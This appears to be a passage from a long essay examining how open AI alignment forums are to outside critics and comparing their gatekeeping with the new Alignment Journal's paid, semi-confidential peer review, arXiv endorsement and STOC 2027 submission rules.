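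Readers downvoted the comment for both quality and agreement. One reader strongly agreed with it but thought its mocking tone had put people off, and the user who wrote it apologised for the tone. Most replies discussed whether LessWrong's members cared what academics thought of them, and hardly any addressed the more important claim that members were reinventing things.

### Refusals, votes and blocks

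There is little evidence that forums refuse posts because they come from critics. LessWrong's moderators told people who thought AI risk was a silly worry that they were welcome to say so elsewhere, but had to engage with the arguments if they wanted to stay. They also said they tried hard not to reject posts merely because they disagreed with them. Outsiders could check this, because the site publishes what it rejects. They could ask philosophers from outside the field to rate how well first posts were argued, then compare the acceptance rates of equally well-argued posts for and against the usual views. Nobody seems to have done so. It is also hard to find a serious outside critic who complains that LessWrong turned down a post, though a critic with a university job might not bother to complain.

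The Alignment Forum's design gives more cause for concern. Members decide which comments to promote, so the people whose assumptions a critic attacks also decide whether their colleagues see the criticism. Many of them are probably scrupulous about this, but a member who disagrees with a comment calling their whole approach misguided has no particular reason to promote it.

Downvotes are a more likely obstacle on LessWrong than refusal. If most voters accept a premise, most will find an argument against it weak and can honestly vote it down. The automatic rate limits can then stop the critic from answering the people who replied. Downvotes can therefore certainly silence a critic, but it is much less clear how often this happens to a good one, since the university user's comment was rude as well as critical.

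Authors can also block particular people from commenting on their posts. In the 2023 discussion, someone suggested giving newcomers the LessWrong writer Duncan Sabien's guide to good argument. Said Achmiz, whom Sabien had blocked, thought the site shouldn't teach its culture with a post that some members couldn't criticise. He argued that the power to block creates a conflict of interest, because an author who dislikes having mistakes pointed out will find a more respectable reason for the block, and will probably believe it.

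Another user answered that Sabien had explained at some length what he disliked about Achmiz's manner, and that the guide had 179 comments, quite a few by Achmiz. The user also pointed out that Achmiz's argument would apply whatever the facts were, because if every explanation an author gives is what a thin-skinned author would say, no author could ever show that a block was justified. This is a fair defense of Sabien, but the conflict of interest remains. In any case, an outsider would usually give up long before an author had reason to block them.

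### Money, friends and shared words

Celia Ford's article in Transformer on the field's insularity focuses much more on personal connections than on forum rules. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his team, told her how much easier it was to take on somebody he knew. An unfamiliar applicant was "literally a random person from the internet", whom he had to assess from scratch. Most employers favor people they know, but this affects critics more than other strangers, because people who think a field is misguided are less likely to have friends in it.

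Ford also describes researchers who share offices, homes and sometimes romantic relationships in a few parts of London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and who depend on the same donors. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI. Critics who can't get funding may be shut out before they have a paper to submit. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of *Transformer*, as the article discloses, so its money has supported at least one rather critical piece.

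The problems Ford reports are mostly duplicated work and weak scrutiny. Researchers who study language processing complained to her that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the mainstream conferences and so rediscover existing methods. Non-academics gave David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, three reasons for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. The first reason is the most worrying, because people who already work with everyone they want to talk to won't look for critics. But Krueger was summarising conversations, and he gives no figures for how common these attitudes are.

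Several of Transformer's readers thought the article was out of date or one-sided. One wrote that most researchers in MATS, a large training programme for alignment research, do publish at a main conference, and pointed to a £15 million British grant scheme for drawing in academics, which could fund only half of the projects it wanted to. Another said that training organisations now advertise on LinkedIn to reach people outside the field's established circles, and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. A third argued that a fast-moving field has to be insular to get anything done. The claim about MATS is probably the most important and would be easy to check. A field whose new recruits submit to open conferences can't stay closed to outsiders for long.

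Some people inside the field have made harsher accusations than Ford. *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* reports on interviews with people who work in it. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that the insularity was deliberate, and that rationalists (LessWrong's core community) wanted to work only with people who saw things their way. A commenter hadn't experienced this and thought the field was reacting to two decades of being ignored by scientists. Both explanations could be true, since people who have been ridiculed for years often stop inviting those who ridiculed them.

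The interviewees also complained about jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and "x-risk", a threat to humanity's survival. The same commenter defended "x-risk" as useful jargon because it names something researchers need to talk about. *Asterisk Mag 08 Communities*, a guide to an issue of the magazine *Asterisk*, summarises an essay in which Sheon Han warned that insular jargon and repetition could make rationalist blogs stagnate. Jargon would put off a mildly interested critic, though not a determined one.

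Even the name of the field can keep people apart. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers a simple definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Someone who checks hiring software for racial bias would then be an AI safety researcher. The paper argues that this definition conflicts with how people and organisations in the field talk. The person checking hiring software will probably never send anything to the Alignment Forum for its moderators to consider.

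### Critics who go elsewhere

Some critics leave because they find a more welcoming group elsewhere. *Abstracted Away* (2026) describes how its writers, who had felt alienated in technical AI research, found a group of critical technology scholars based at Stanford's Graduate School of Education. One of the writers hosted a reading session there on a paper about eugenic ideas behind modern AI. They liked the group partly because it welcomed criticism of a work's values and assumptions. The paper is about AI research in general, not LessWrong, and doesn't report that anyone had excluded them. Their reasons sound much like those of the alignment researchers who wanted a closed forum, since both groups wanted to talk without defending their starting point every time. Critics who move to a friendlier group have better conversations, but the people they were criticising no longer hear them.

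Academic habits also keep critics off the forums. *Disciplined iconoclasm*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions David Thorstad, a philosopher who writes critically about the movement and prefers the scrutiny of academic publishing to relying heavily on blogs and forums. Hiring committees also give academics little credit for a well-received LessWrong comment.

The best evidence that research communities can separate without restricting membership comes from Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. From about 102,000 papers at 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, they selected 6,442 that dealt with AI safety or AI ethics. Anyone may submit a paper to these conferences, though reviewers decide which are accepted. Roytburg and Miller classified the papers by keyword, linked people who had written together, and found that 83.1%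 of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics.

To test whether chance could explain the pattern, they then kept the co-author network fixed and randomly reassigned the labels "safety" and "ethics".

| Measure | Real labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest routes between the fields that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
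| Shortest routes that run through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |

The first row shows a real gap, though not an enormous one. In the last row, a small elite carries more than 85% of the connections between the fields, a finding Roytburg and Miller emphasise. But that elite would carry nearly as many if the field labels meant nothing, because a few people write papers with a great many others. Just over half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, so the two groups are less separate than the headline figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. That is plausible, although they measured who wrote with whom and not the reasons for it.

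Alignment researchers sometimes say that ethicists are the ones who won't cooperate. A commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* had heard that ethicists were unhelpful when people from alignment approached them, but wondered whether alignment people were just bad at politics. This is hearsay, and ethicists could probably offer similar secondhand accounts about alignment researchers.

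### Criticism that the forums welcomed

Anyone can read LessWrong and the Alignment Forum free, quote them and criticise them in print. This helps critics, and universities don't always offer the same access. When Ahmed presented early results from the *First Monday* study, Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, opened the talk only to the university's staff and students and announced that it wouldn't be recorded. An alignment researcher without a Princeton login couldn't have heard what she said about the field. There may have been good reasons to keep unfinished work private, and organisers of alignment workshops give the same reasons.

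The forums also publish blunt criticism. Krueger warned on LessWrong that some of the site's claims lead established academics to think its members are at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know least and feel most certain. *Against EA community received wisdom*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that a "rot" in the community was a reason not to trust that forum or LessWrong. Richard Ngo urged the field to pay more attention to its legitimacy, and *JWS's Shortform* called his post well timed and recommended it to everyone working in AI safety. Critics sometimes speak even at invitation-only events. Christopher Summerfield told FAR.AI's London workshop that research on scheming might be misleading.

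These people all accept enough of the field's premises to want it to succeed, and they know how to talk to the people in it. Krueger works on AI safety, Ngo wrote its best-known curriculum, and Summerfield has a post at a government institute that studies AI risk. The critic of the "rot" thought the movement could become very good if it fixed its problems.

Ahmed's complaint on the podcast that the field's big names never have to say what would be lost if they were wrong is a bit too strong. *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* draws on interviews with 17 experts, who had plenty to say about the field's failures. One reader thought their complaints came from two camps. One wanted the field to be less theoretical, less insular and less extreme, and the other wanted more independence from the big AI companies and more work on policy. If that reader is right, much of the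 self-criticism is an argument between these camps. It can still be useful, but neither camp is likely to ask whether the field should exist.

### How much do the gates explain?

The restrictions probably explain a fairly small part of the insularity. Safety and ethics researchers keep apart even at conferences where anyone can submit a paper. The timing also suggests that LessWrong's filter wasn't the main cause. The moderators tightened it in April 2023, but the community was already close and had its own canon when Ahmed's team began studying it in 2022. The Alignment Forum's membership rule is older and could have contributed more, but few academics on the ethics side had ever tried to join.

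Outside scrutiny is also rare for work that anyone can examine. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. With a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such a check could still be as high as 28%, and Navaie did all the checking himself. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations, so these researchers were open about their doubts. Outsiders can replicate a published paper without being members of any forum, but people mostly don't because replication takes months and brings little credit.

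An invented example shows why opening the forums might change so little. Suppose 100 academics have a serious criticism of alignment research. Ten try to post it on LessWrong, the moderators accept eight of the posts, and half of those, four, get a proper reply. If the moderators accepted all ten, and readers paid as much attention as before, five would get a reply. If 30 academics tried and the moderators accepted posts at the same rate as now, 24 would get through and 12 would get a reply. In this example, most of the criticism goes unheard because 90 of the academics never think of posting it there.

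However, some of the 90 may stay away because of the restrictions. Hase warned in 2021 that academics who heard the main forum was closed to them would take the field less seriously, and a critic who expects a rejection won't put time into writing a post. The restrictions' reputation could therefore do more harm than the moderators' rejections. Surveying academics who have published criticisms of the field would show how many had considered posting on the forums and what had stopped them.

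Required reading probably affects critics more than any other restriction, because they must learn the field's shared vocabulary before they can join. Funding and friendship had already brought together people with similar views. The reading requirement makes it harder for anyone else to tell them they are wrong, and the moderators who decide whether a critic has understood the material were convinced by it themselves.

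## Can a peer-reviewed journal do the same job more fairly?

A critic who won't adopt a forum's vocabulary can still submit a paper to a journal, where editors must judge the quality of the paper rather than whether its author belongs. Hase compared the Alignment Forum unfavourably with academic journals and conferences for much the same reason. In March 2026, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced the Alignment Journal, which gives alignment researchers this option.

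The Alignment Journal's founders think forum feedback is fast but uneven, though they don't complain that forums are closed. In the plan the journal published in April, they add that outsiders can't interpret the feedback. Someone on a hiring committee who sees that a post has 65 karma can't tell whether three experts checked the proof or 40 people liked the introduction. Universities also regard forum comments as informal, so an expert who spends a day finding the flaw in an argument gets no professional credit. The founders think workshops have poor filters too, are expensive to attend and don't give researchers a formal publication.

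They chose a journal over a conference so that papers could come out all year and editors could find reviewers in neighbouring fields. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) gave a similar reason when it dropped its single annual deadline in October. Its editors had been assigning all the reviewers at once, so they had to choose people who were available but didn't necessarily know the subject.

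### How a paper gets through

An author first posts the paper, under their own name, to one of five public repositories: arXiv, SSRN, ECCC, PhilPapers or PsyArXiv. A senior editor then handles it or, more often, recruits an "action editor" to run the review under supervision. Editors can reject a paper without sending it to reviewers (a desk rejection) if it clearly fails the journal's criteria.

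Papers that pass this stage appear on the journal's homepage, where any researcher can volunteer to review them. The journal started in September 2026 with papers from invited authors and planned to open to everyone in October. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in a blog post, *The Alignment Journal: Our Approach and Related Projects*, that anyone could submit. That day the journal listed four papers under review and had found three of the nine reviewers it wanted for them.

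Volunteering gives strangers a way in that the Alignment Forum lacks. An interpretability researcher unknown to the editors can see a paper on her subject and offer to review it. The moderator who turned Hase down admitted that he missed much of the work in interpretability, and a public list of papers lets people who follow a subject come forward. Editors still choose among the volunteers. PeerJ, a publisher of science journals, has a similar scheme, and its *List of manuscripts available for review volunteers* warns that volunteering doesn't guarantee an invitation, since reviewers need relevant qualifications and no conflicts of interest. Some volunteers will be the author's friends or rivals. The Alignment Journal's founders think the resulting bias is probably smaller than when authors suggest their own reviewers, which most journals allow.

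*An Alignment Journal: Features and Policies* describes a semi-confidential review process, with rules that the founders called tentative. The reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors don't know who is reviewing it. The founders think it is hopeless to hide authors' names now that papers appear as preprints and language models can guess who wrote them. If the journal accepts the paper, it names the reviewers unless an editor makes an exception. If it rejects the paper, the reviewers stay anonymous, but the authors can have the whole exchange made public if they think the review was unfair or careless.

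The journal makes decisions about papers, but the people making them know who wrote each paper. A famous author may well get the benefit of the doubt on a weak argument when an unknown author wouldn't. The founders also concede that an anonymous reviewer could unjustly block a good paper and never be identified.

The public list also lets anyone work out later which listed papers the journal never published. The founders treat this mostly as a risk because they worry it will put some authors off, though most of the feedback they have had on the idea is positive. The benefit is that a sceptic could follow those papers for five years and count how many became influential elsewhere. Nobody can do this for the people whose applications to the Alignment Forum went unanswered. The count would miss desk rejections, because the journal lists a paper only after it has passed the first screening.

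Authors and reviewers may use language models as much as they like, provided they take responsibility for the result. This is far more relaxed than LessWrong's policy on machine-written text. The founders expected to reject poor submissions by hand at first, whether people or AI had written them. The Alignment Journal has since described tools it is developing as AI takes on more of peer review. The founders have also considered giving reviewers a report from a specialised AI service, which would cost $30 to $50 a paper. Reviewers would see it only after writing their own reports, so that it didn't influence them all in the same direction.

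### What a review is worth

The LessWrong team didn't have the staff to give outsiders feedback on everything they sent. The journal hopes to solve that problem by paying reviewers. Its founders expected to offer roughly $500 to $2,000 per review and thought an average of about $3,000 per paper would be reasonable.

They proposed a formula as a starting point. A reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, doubled if the review was excellent, and another $100 for each week they finished ahead of a four-week deadline. One reviewer would also earn $300 for writing a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses, called a reviewer abstract. For a 20-page paper, two reviewers might earn these amounts:

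| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, plus reviewer abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $500 | $500 |
| Bonus for excellence | $0 | $500 |
| Bonus for speed | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | $0 | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

Somebody has to decide which reviews deserve the bonus for excellence. The founders acknowledge that editors might favour people they know, and that reviewers might think their pay depends on whether they liked the paper. The page rate also gives editors a reason to prefer short papers, since the base pay for a 60-page paper would be $1,300. The founders think this is partly fair, because long papers take longer to review. Some of the best reviewers can't take the money, including many government researchers and foreign students on education visas. They could have it sent to a charity, but the founders admit this is a much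 weaker incentive.

The founders had already tried a simpler scheme for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference in the ILIAD series on the mathematics of alignment. Reviewers were to receive $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for a reviewer abstract. With an average of 2.5 reviews per paper at about $300 each, plus the abstract, the total came to around $850 a paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors after the conference.

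This evidence is encouraging but limited. ODYSSEY shows that alignment researchers will review papers when promised payment, but not that the promise improves their reviews. The founders couldn't separate the effect of the money from that of the conference deadline, and they had no unpaid reviewers for comparison. When they described the trial in April 2026, they hadn't yet paid anyone or asked the reviewers what they thought.

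A $3,000 review is a small expense compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 that the founders estimate a typical American research paper costs to produce, but it would be far too expensive for a forum. At the Alignment Forum's 2021 rate of two posts a day, reviewing all posts at $3,000 each would cost about $2.2 million a year, well above the $1.4 million that Lightcone said it needed to keep all its projects going. The journal can afford to be thorough because it handles far fewer papers and donors are paying for its first year.

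### What readers get

Most journals reduce several experts' reading of a paper to a decision to accept or reject it. The Alignment Journal also publishes the reviewer abstract, which it now calls a review summary, alongside the authors' own abstract. For ODYSSEY, the suggested length was 150 to 500 words, and reviewers were told to describe a paper's deficiencies explicitly, not just call it weak, so readers could judge for themselves.

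Two of the ODYSSEY abstracts show how frank they can be. Daniel Herrmann reviewed a paper by Abram Demski on when an agent using a certain decision theory would want to keep using it. Herrmann warned that the theorems depended on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic", but thought the paper would reward careful readers interested in the subject. An anonymous reviewer described the main result of a paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson as "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. Anonymity may have made this criticism easier to write, since Aaronson is a famous computer scientist who now sits on the journal's advisory board.

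An outsider learns much more from either abstract than from a karma score. However, the founders picked these examples to promote the idea, and authors have some power over what reviewers write about their papers. An author who can't persuade the reviewer or editor to change the wording can withdraw the paper, and then the journal publishes nothing. The founders had feared arguments over the wording at ODYSSEY but saw very few. That may be because the reviewers were fair or because they were careful to be polite.

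The journal may also bring back some of the forum's opacity through its awards. Its founders want a modest bar for acceptance and a few awards for the best papers. They acknowledge that editors would then confer most of the prestige through these awards, in a process that is less transparent and harder to appeal than ordinary review. An unknown author could be published fairly, but the awards could still go to people the editors know.

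### Appeals and an ombudsman

Authors who think an editor has made a mistake can appeal to the full board of eight senior editors. Complaints about a senior or managing editor can go to an ombudsman, an advisory board member who has agreed to hear them. The advisors don't normally handle papers, so they should have less reason to defend a decision.

On paper, this appeals process is clearly better than LessWrong's, where the only step beyond Habryka is to try to have him replaced, which is hardly practical for someone with one rejected post. But it will work only if the people involved are willing to overrule one another. The board that hears an appeal includes the editor who made the decision, who would have to stand aside, and in a field this small the ombudsman will often know both sides. The journal had only just opened in October, so nobody can yet say how often appeals succeed.

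### Whose work is out of scope?

The Alignment Journal is meant for theory, or at least experiments that test a general idea. When it set out its scope in September, it asked for claims whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A proof that a certain kind of oversight can't work would qualify, but a measurement of how often one company's chatbot lies probably wouldn't. The journal does, however, welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems.

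The editors expect to desk-reject new benchmarks, evaluations that bring no conceptual advance, and interpretability papers that report what the researchers found inside a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They also expect to desk-reject surveys "without deep synthesis". Hase and Shen's survey summarised 70 papers, so it might well have been rejected under that rule, however useful people found it. Hase would at least have known why, and could have sent the survey elsewhere the same week.

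Many of the critics who never post on the forums won't be able to publish in the journal either. For now, it is unlikely to review work on the ethics, governance or social effects of AI, which rules out most research on biased hiring software. Critics who argue on the field's own terms have a better chance. Counterexamples, impossibility proofs and refutations of published results are in scope, and the editors say they want more of them. But an accepted paper must also be "the most valuable thing to read now for at least some alignment researchers". A paper arguing that alignment researchers are working on the wrong problem might meet that standard, but only if the editors could imagine one of those researchers wanting to read it.

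These limits partly reflect whom the founders could recruit, because a journal can't review a subject properly if none of its editors knows it. The senior editors decide on scope and on new editors by consensus, so any of the eight can block a change. If nobody on the board values a subject, it is unlikely to get an editor, and papers on it will stay out. Moderators on the Alignment Forum similarly overlooked subjects they didn't value, but the journal has published its exclusions, so outsiders can argue for changes.

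The journal's leaders only partly overlap with the Alignment Forum's writers. Among the 15 people on its two boards, the advisors Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving and the senior editors Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet link to forum profiles in their biographies. Victoria Krakovna, an advisor, and Jan Kulveit, a senior editor, have also written for the forum. A profile doesn't prove membership, since Hase has one. Four of the eight senior editors (Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Tim Rudner, Andrew Saxe and Benjamin Van Roy) hold university posts and link to no forum profile. Forum insiders therefore can't run the journal by themselves, but forum regulars should easily find an editor who understands their work.

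### ArXiv's endorsement rules

The journal requires a preprint, so the repositories' rules also affect who can submit. ArXiv, the obvious choice for most alignment papers, has required new authors to have an endorsement since 2004. Until January 2026, an email address from a university or research institute was usually enough. Newcomers now need either both such an address and authorship of an earlier arXiv paper in the same area, or a personal endorsement from an established arXiv author.

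Endorsement on arXiv involves some judgment of who a person is, although people sometimes describe it as a way to limit volume without doing that. ArXiv asks endorsers to know the person or look at the paper, and to refuse people who are unfamiliar with the basic facts of the field. That is quite close to what LessWrong's moderators ask of newcomers. Endorsers don't check whether the paper is correct. An endorsement is much easier to get than Alignment Forum membership, because it takes only one willing endorser out of many thousands, whereas several forum members have to be excited about someone's work. Knowing people still helps, since a new doctoral student can ask a supervisor, while an independent researcher may have to write to strangers.

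Some conferences have a milder version of the same barrier. Algorithmic Learning Theory, a conference on the mathematics of machine learning, takes submissions through the website OpenReview. The conference's *Submission instructions* warn that people who sign up without an institutional email address may wait up to two weeks for an account, while everyone else gets one automatically. An independent researcher who signed up a week before the 12 October deadline could have missed it. But people can plan for this delay, so it does much less harm than a refusal.

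The Alignment Journal requires a preprint but makes exceptions for types of paper that a repository doesn't accept. It needs these exceptions because, since late 2025, arXiv's computer science section has refused surveys and position papers until a journal or conference has accepted them. Otherwise, a survey's author would need a preprint to get into the journal and an acceptance to post the preprint. The exception doesn't mention authors who can't find an arXiv endorser, though they could try another of the five repositories or email the editors.

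### Five papers and a video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has introduced experimental submission rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, its programme committee said that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the new rules, nobody may submit more than five papers. Every submission is public and carries its authors' names, and one of them has to explain the work in a video. Authors and reviewers can use AI.

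STOC's limit of five papers applies equally to famous professors and unknown students, but it mostly restricts professors, since few students have six papers to send. LessWrong instead limits newcomers to a post a week and lets regulars write more. A cap like STOC's is therefore much fairer to newcomers, but it is a weak way to control volume. The previous two editions had drawn about 800 submissions, and in November 2026 the public list for 2027 showed 1,665. There might have been more without the cap, but if 900 first-time submitters each sent one paper, it would not stop any of them.

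The video is probably the better idea. Making one takes an author a few hours at most, and a committee member can often tell within minutes whether the speaker understands the proof. Someone could read out an AI-written script, but doing so convincingly would be harder than submitting a paper they hadn't understood. LessWrong could do the same for newcomers whose posts its software wrongly flags as machine-written. They now have to persuade a moderator in a message, which a machine could also have written. A two-minute video would be better evidence, though anonymous writers might reasonably refuse to make one.

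Publishing names and submissions is harder to judge. It should discourage careless papers, because a bad one stays attached to its author's name. It might also discourage a nervous student from submitting a good paper, since a student has more to lose from a public rejection than a professor does.

### Comparing the gates

| | Alignment Forum membership | Alignment Journal | arXiv endorsement | STOC 2027 |
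|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the gatekeepers judge | A person's record | A paper, with its author's name visible | Mainly a person's standing in the field | A paper, with its authors' names visible |
| Labour | Little, done irregularly by staff | About $3,000 a paper for reviewers, plus editors' time | A few minutes for an endorser | A full committee, plus a video from every author |
| Delay | Indefinite | Probably a month or more | As long as it takes to find an endorser | Months, on a fixed timetable |
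| Reasons given | Usually none | Reviewers' comments, or a published rule on scope | None required | Usually reviewers' comments |
| Appeal | A message to the team | The full board, then an ombudsman for complaints about editors | Ask another endorser | Usually only to submit elsewhere |
| Likely wrongful exclusions | Able people whom no member has noticed | Good work outside the scope, or that a reviewer misjudges | Able people with no contacts | A prolific author's sixth paper, and people who dread public rejection |

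For a finished paper on alignment theory, the journal is fairer than the forum in almost every way that matters to an outsider. The author gets a decision, reasons for it and somewhere to complain. But the journal is slower. A forum post can have expert replies by the evening, while the journal gives its reviewers four weeks before authors start to respond. The founders hope to shorten the whole process to about a month, but they don't expect to manage it at first.

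The journal isn't an alternative, though, for most of what people write on the Alignment Forum. A researcher with half an idea has nothing to submit, and neither does someone who wants to correct a mistake in another person's post in two sentences. Hase mainly wanted to use the forum to answer questions about his own survey, and publishing in a journal would not have let him do that. For contributions like these, the fairer comparison is with the forum's own submission queue. The queue has no ombudsman, which a short correction hardly needs, but the forum promises a quick answer and a brief reason for any rejection.

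The two could still help each other. The Alignment Forum has never had a clear standard for membership, and the journal will soon produce a public list of people whose alignment work has satisfied expert reviewers, and another of the reviewers themselves. The forum could offer membership to anyone on either list. This would take almost no work from the LessWrong team, and outsiders would know how to qualify. But this route would be limited by the journal's scope, so a theorist could qualify with one good proof, while someone who builds benchmarks or studies the insides of particular models would still have to wait for a member to notice them.
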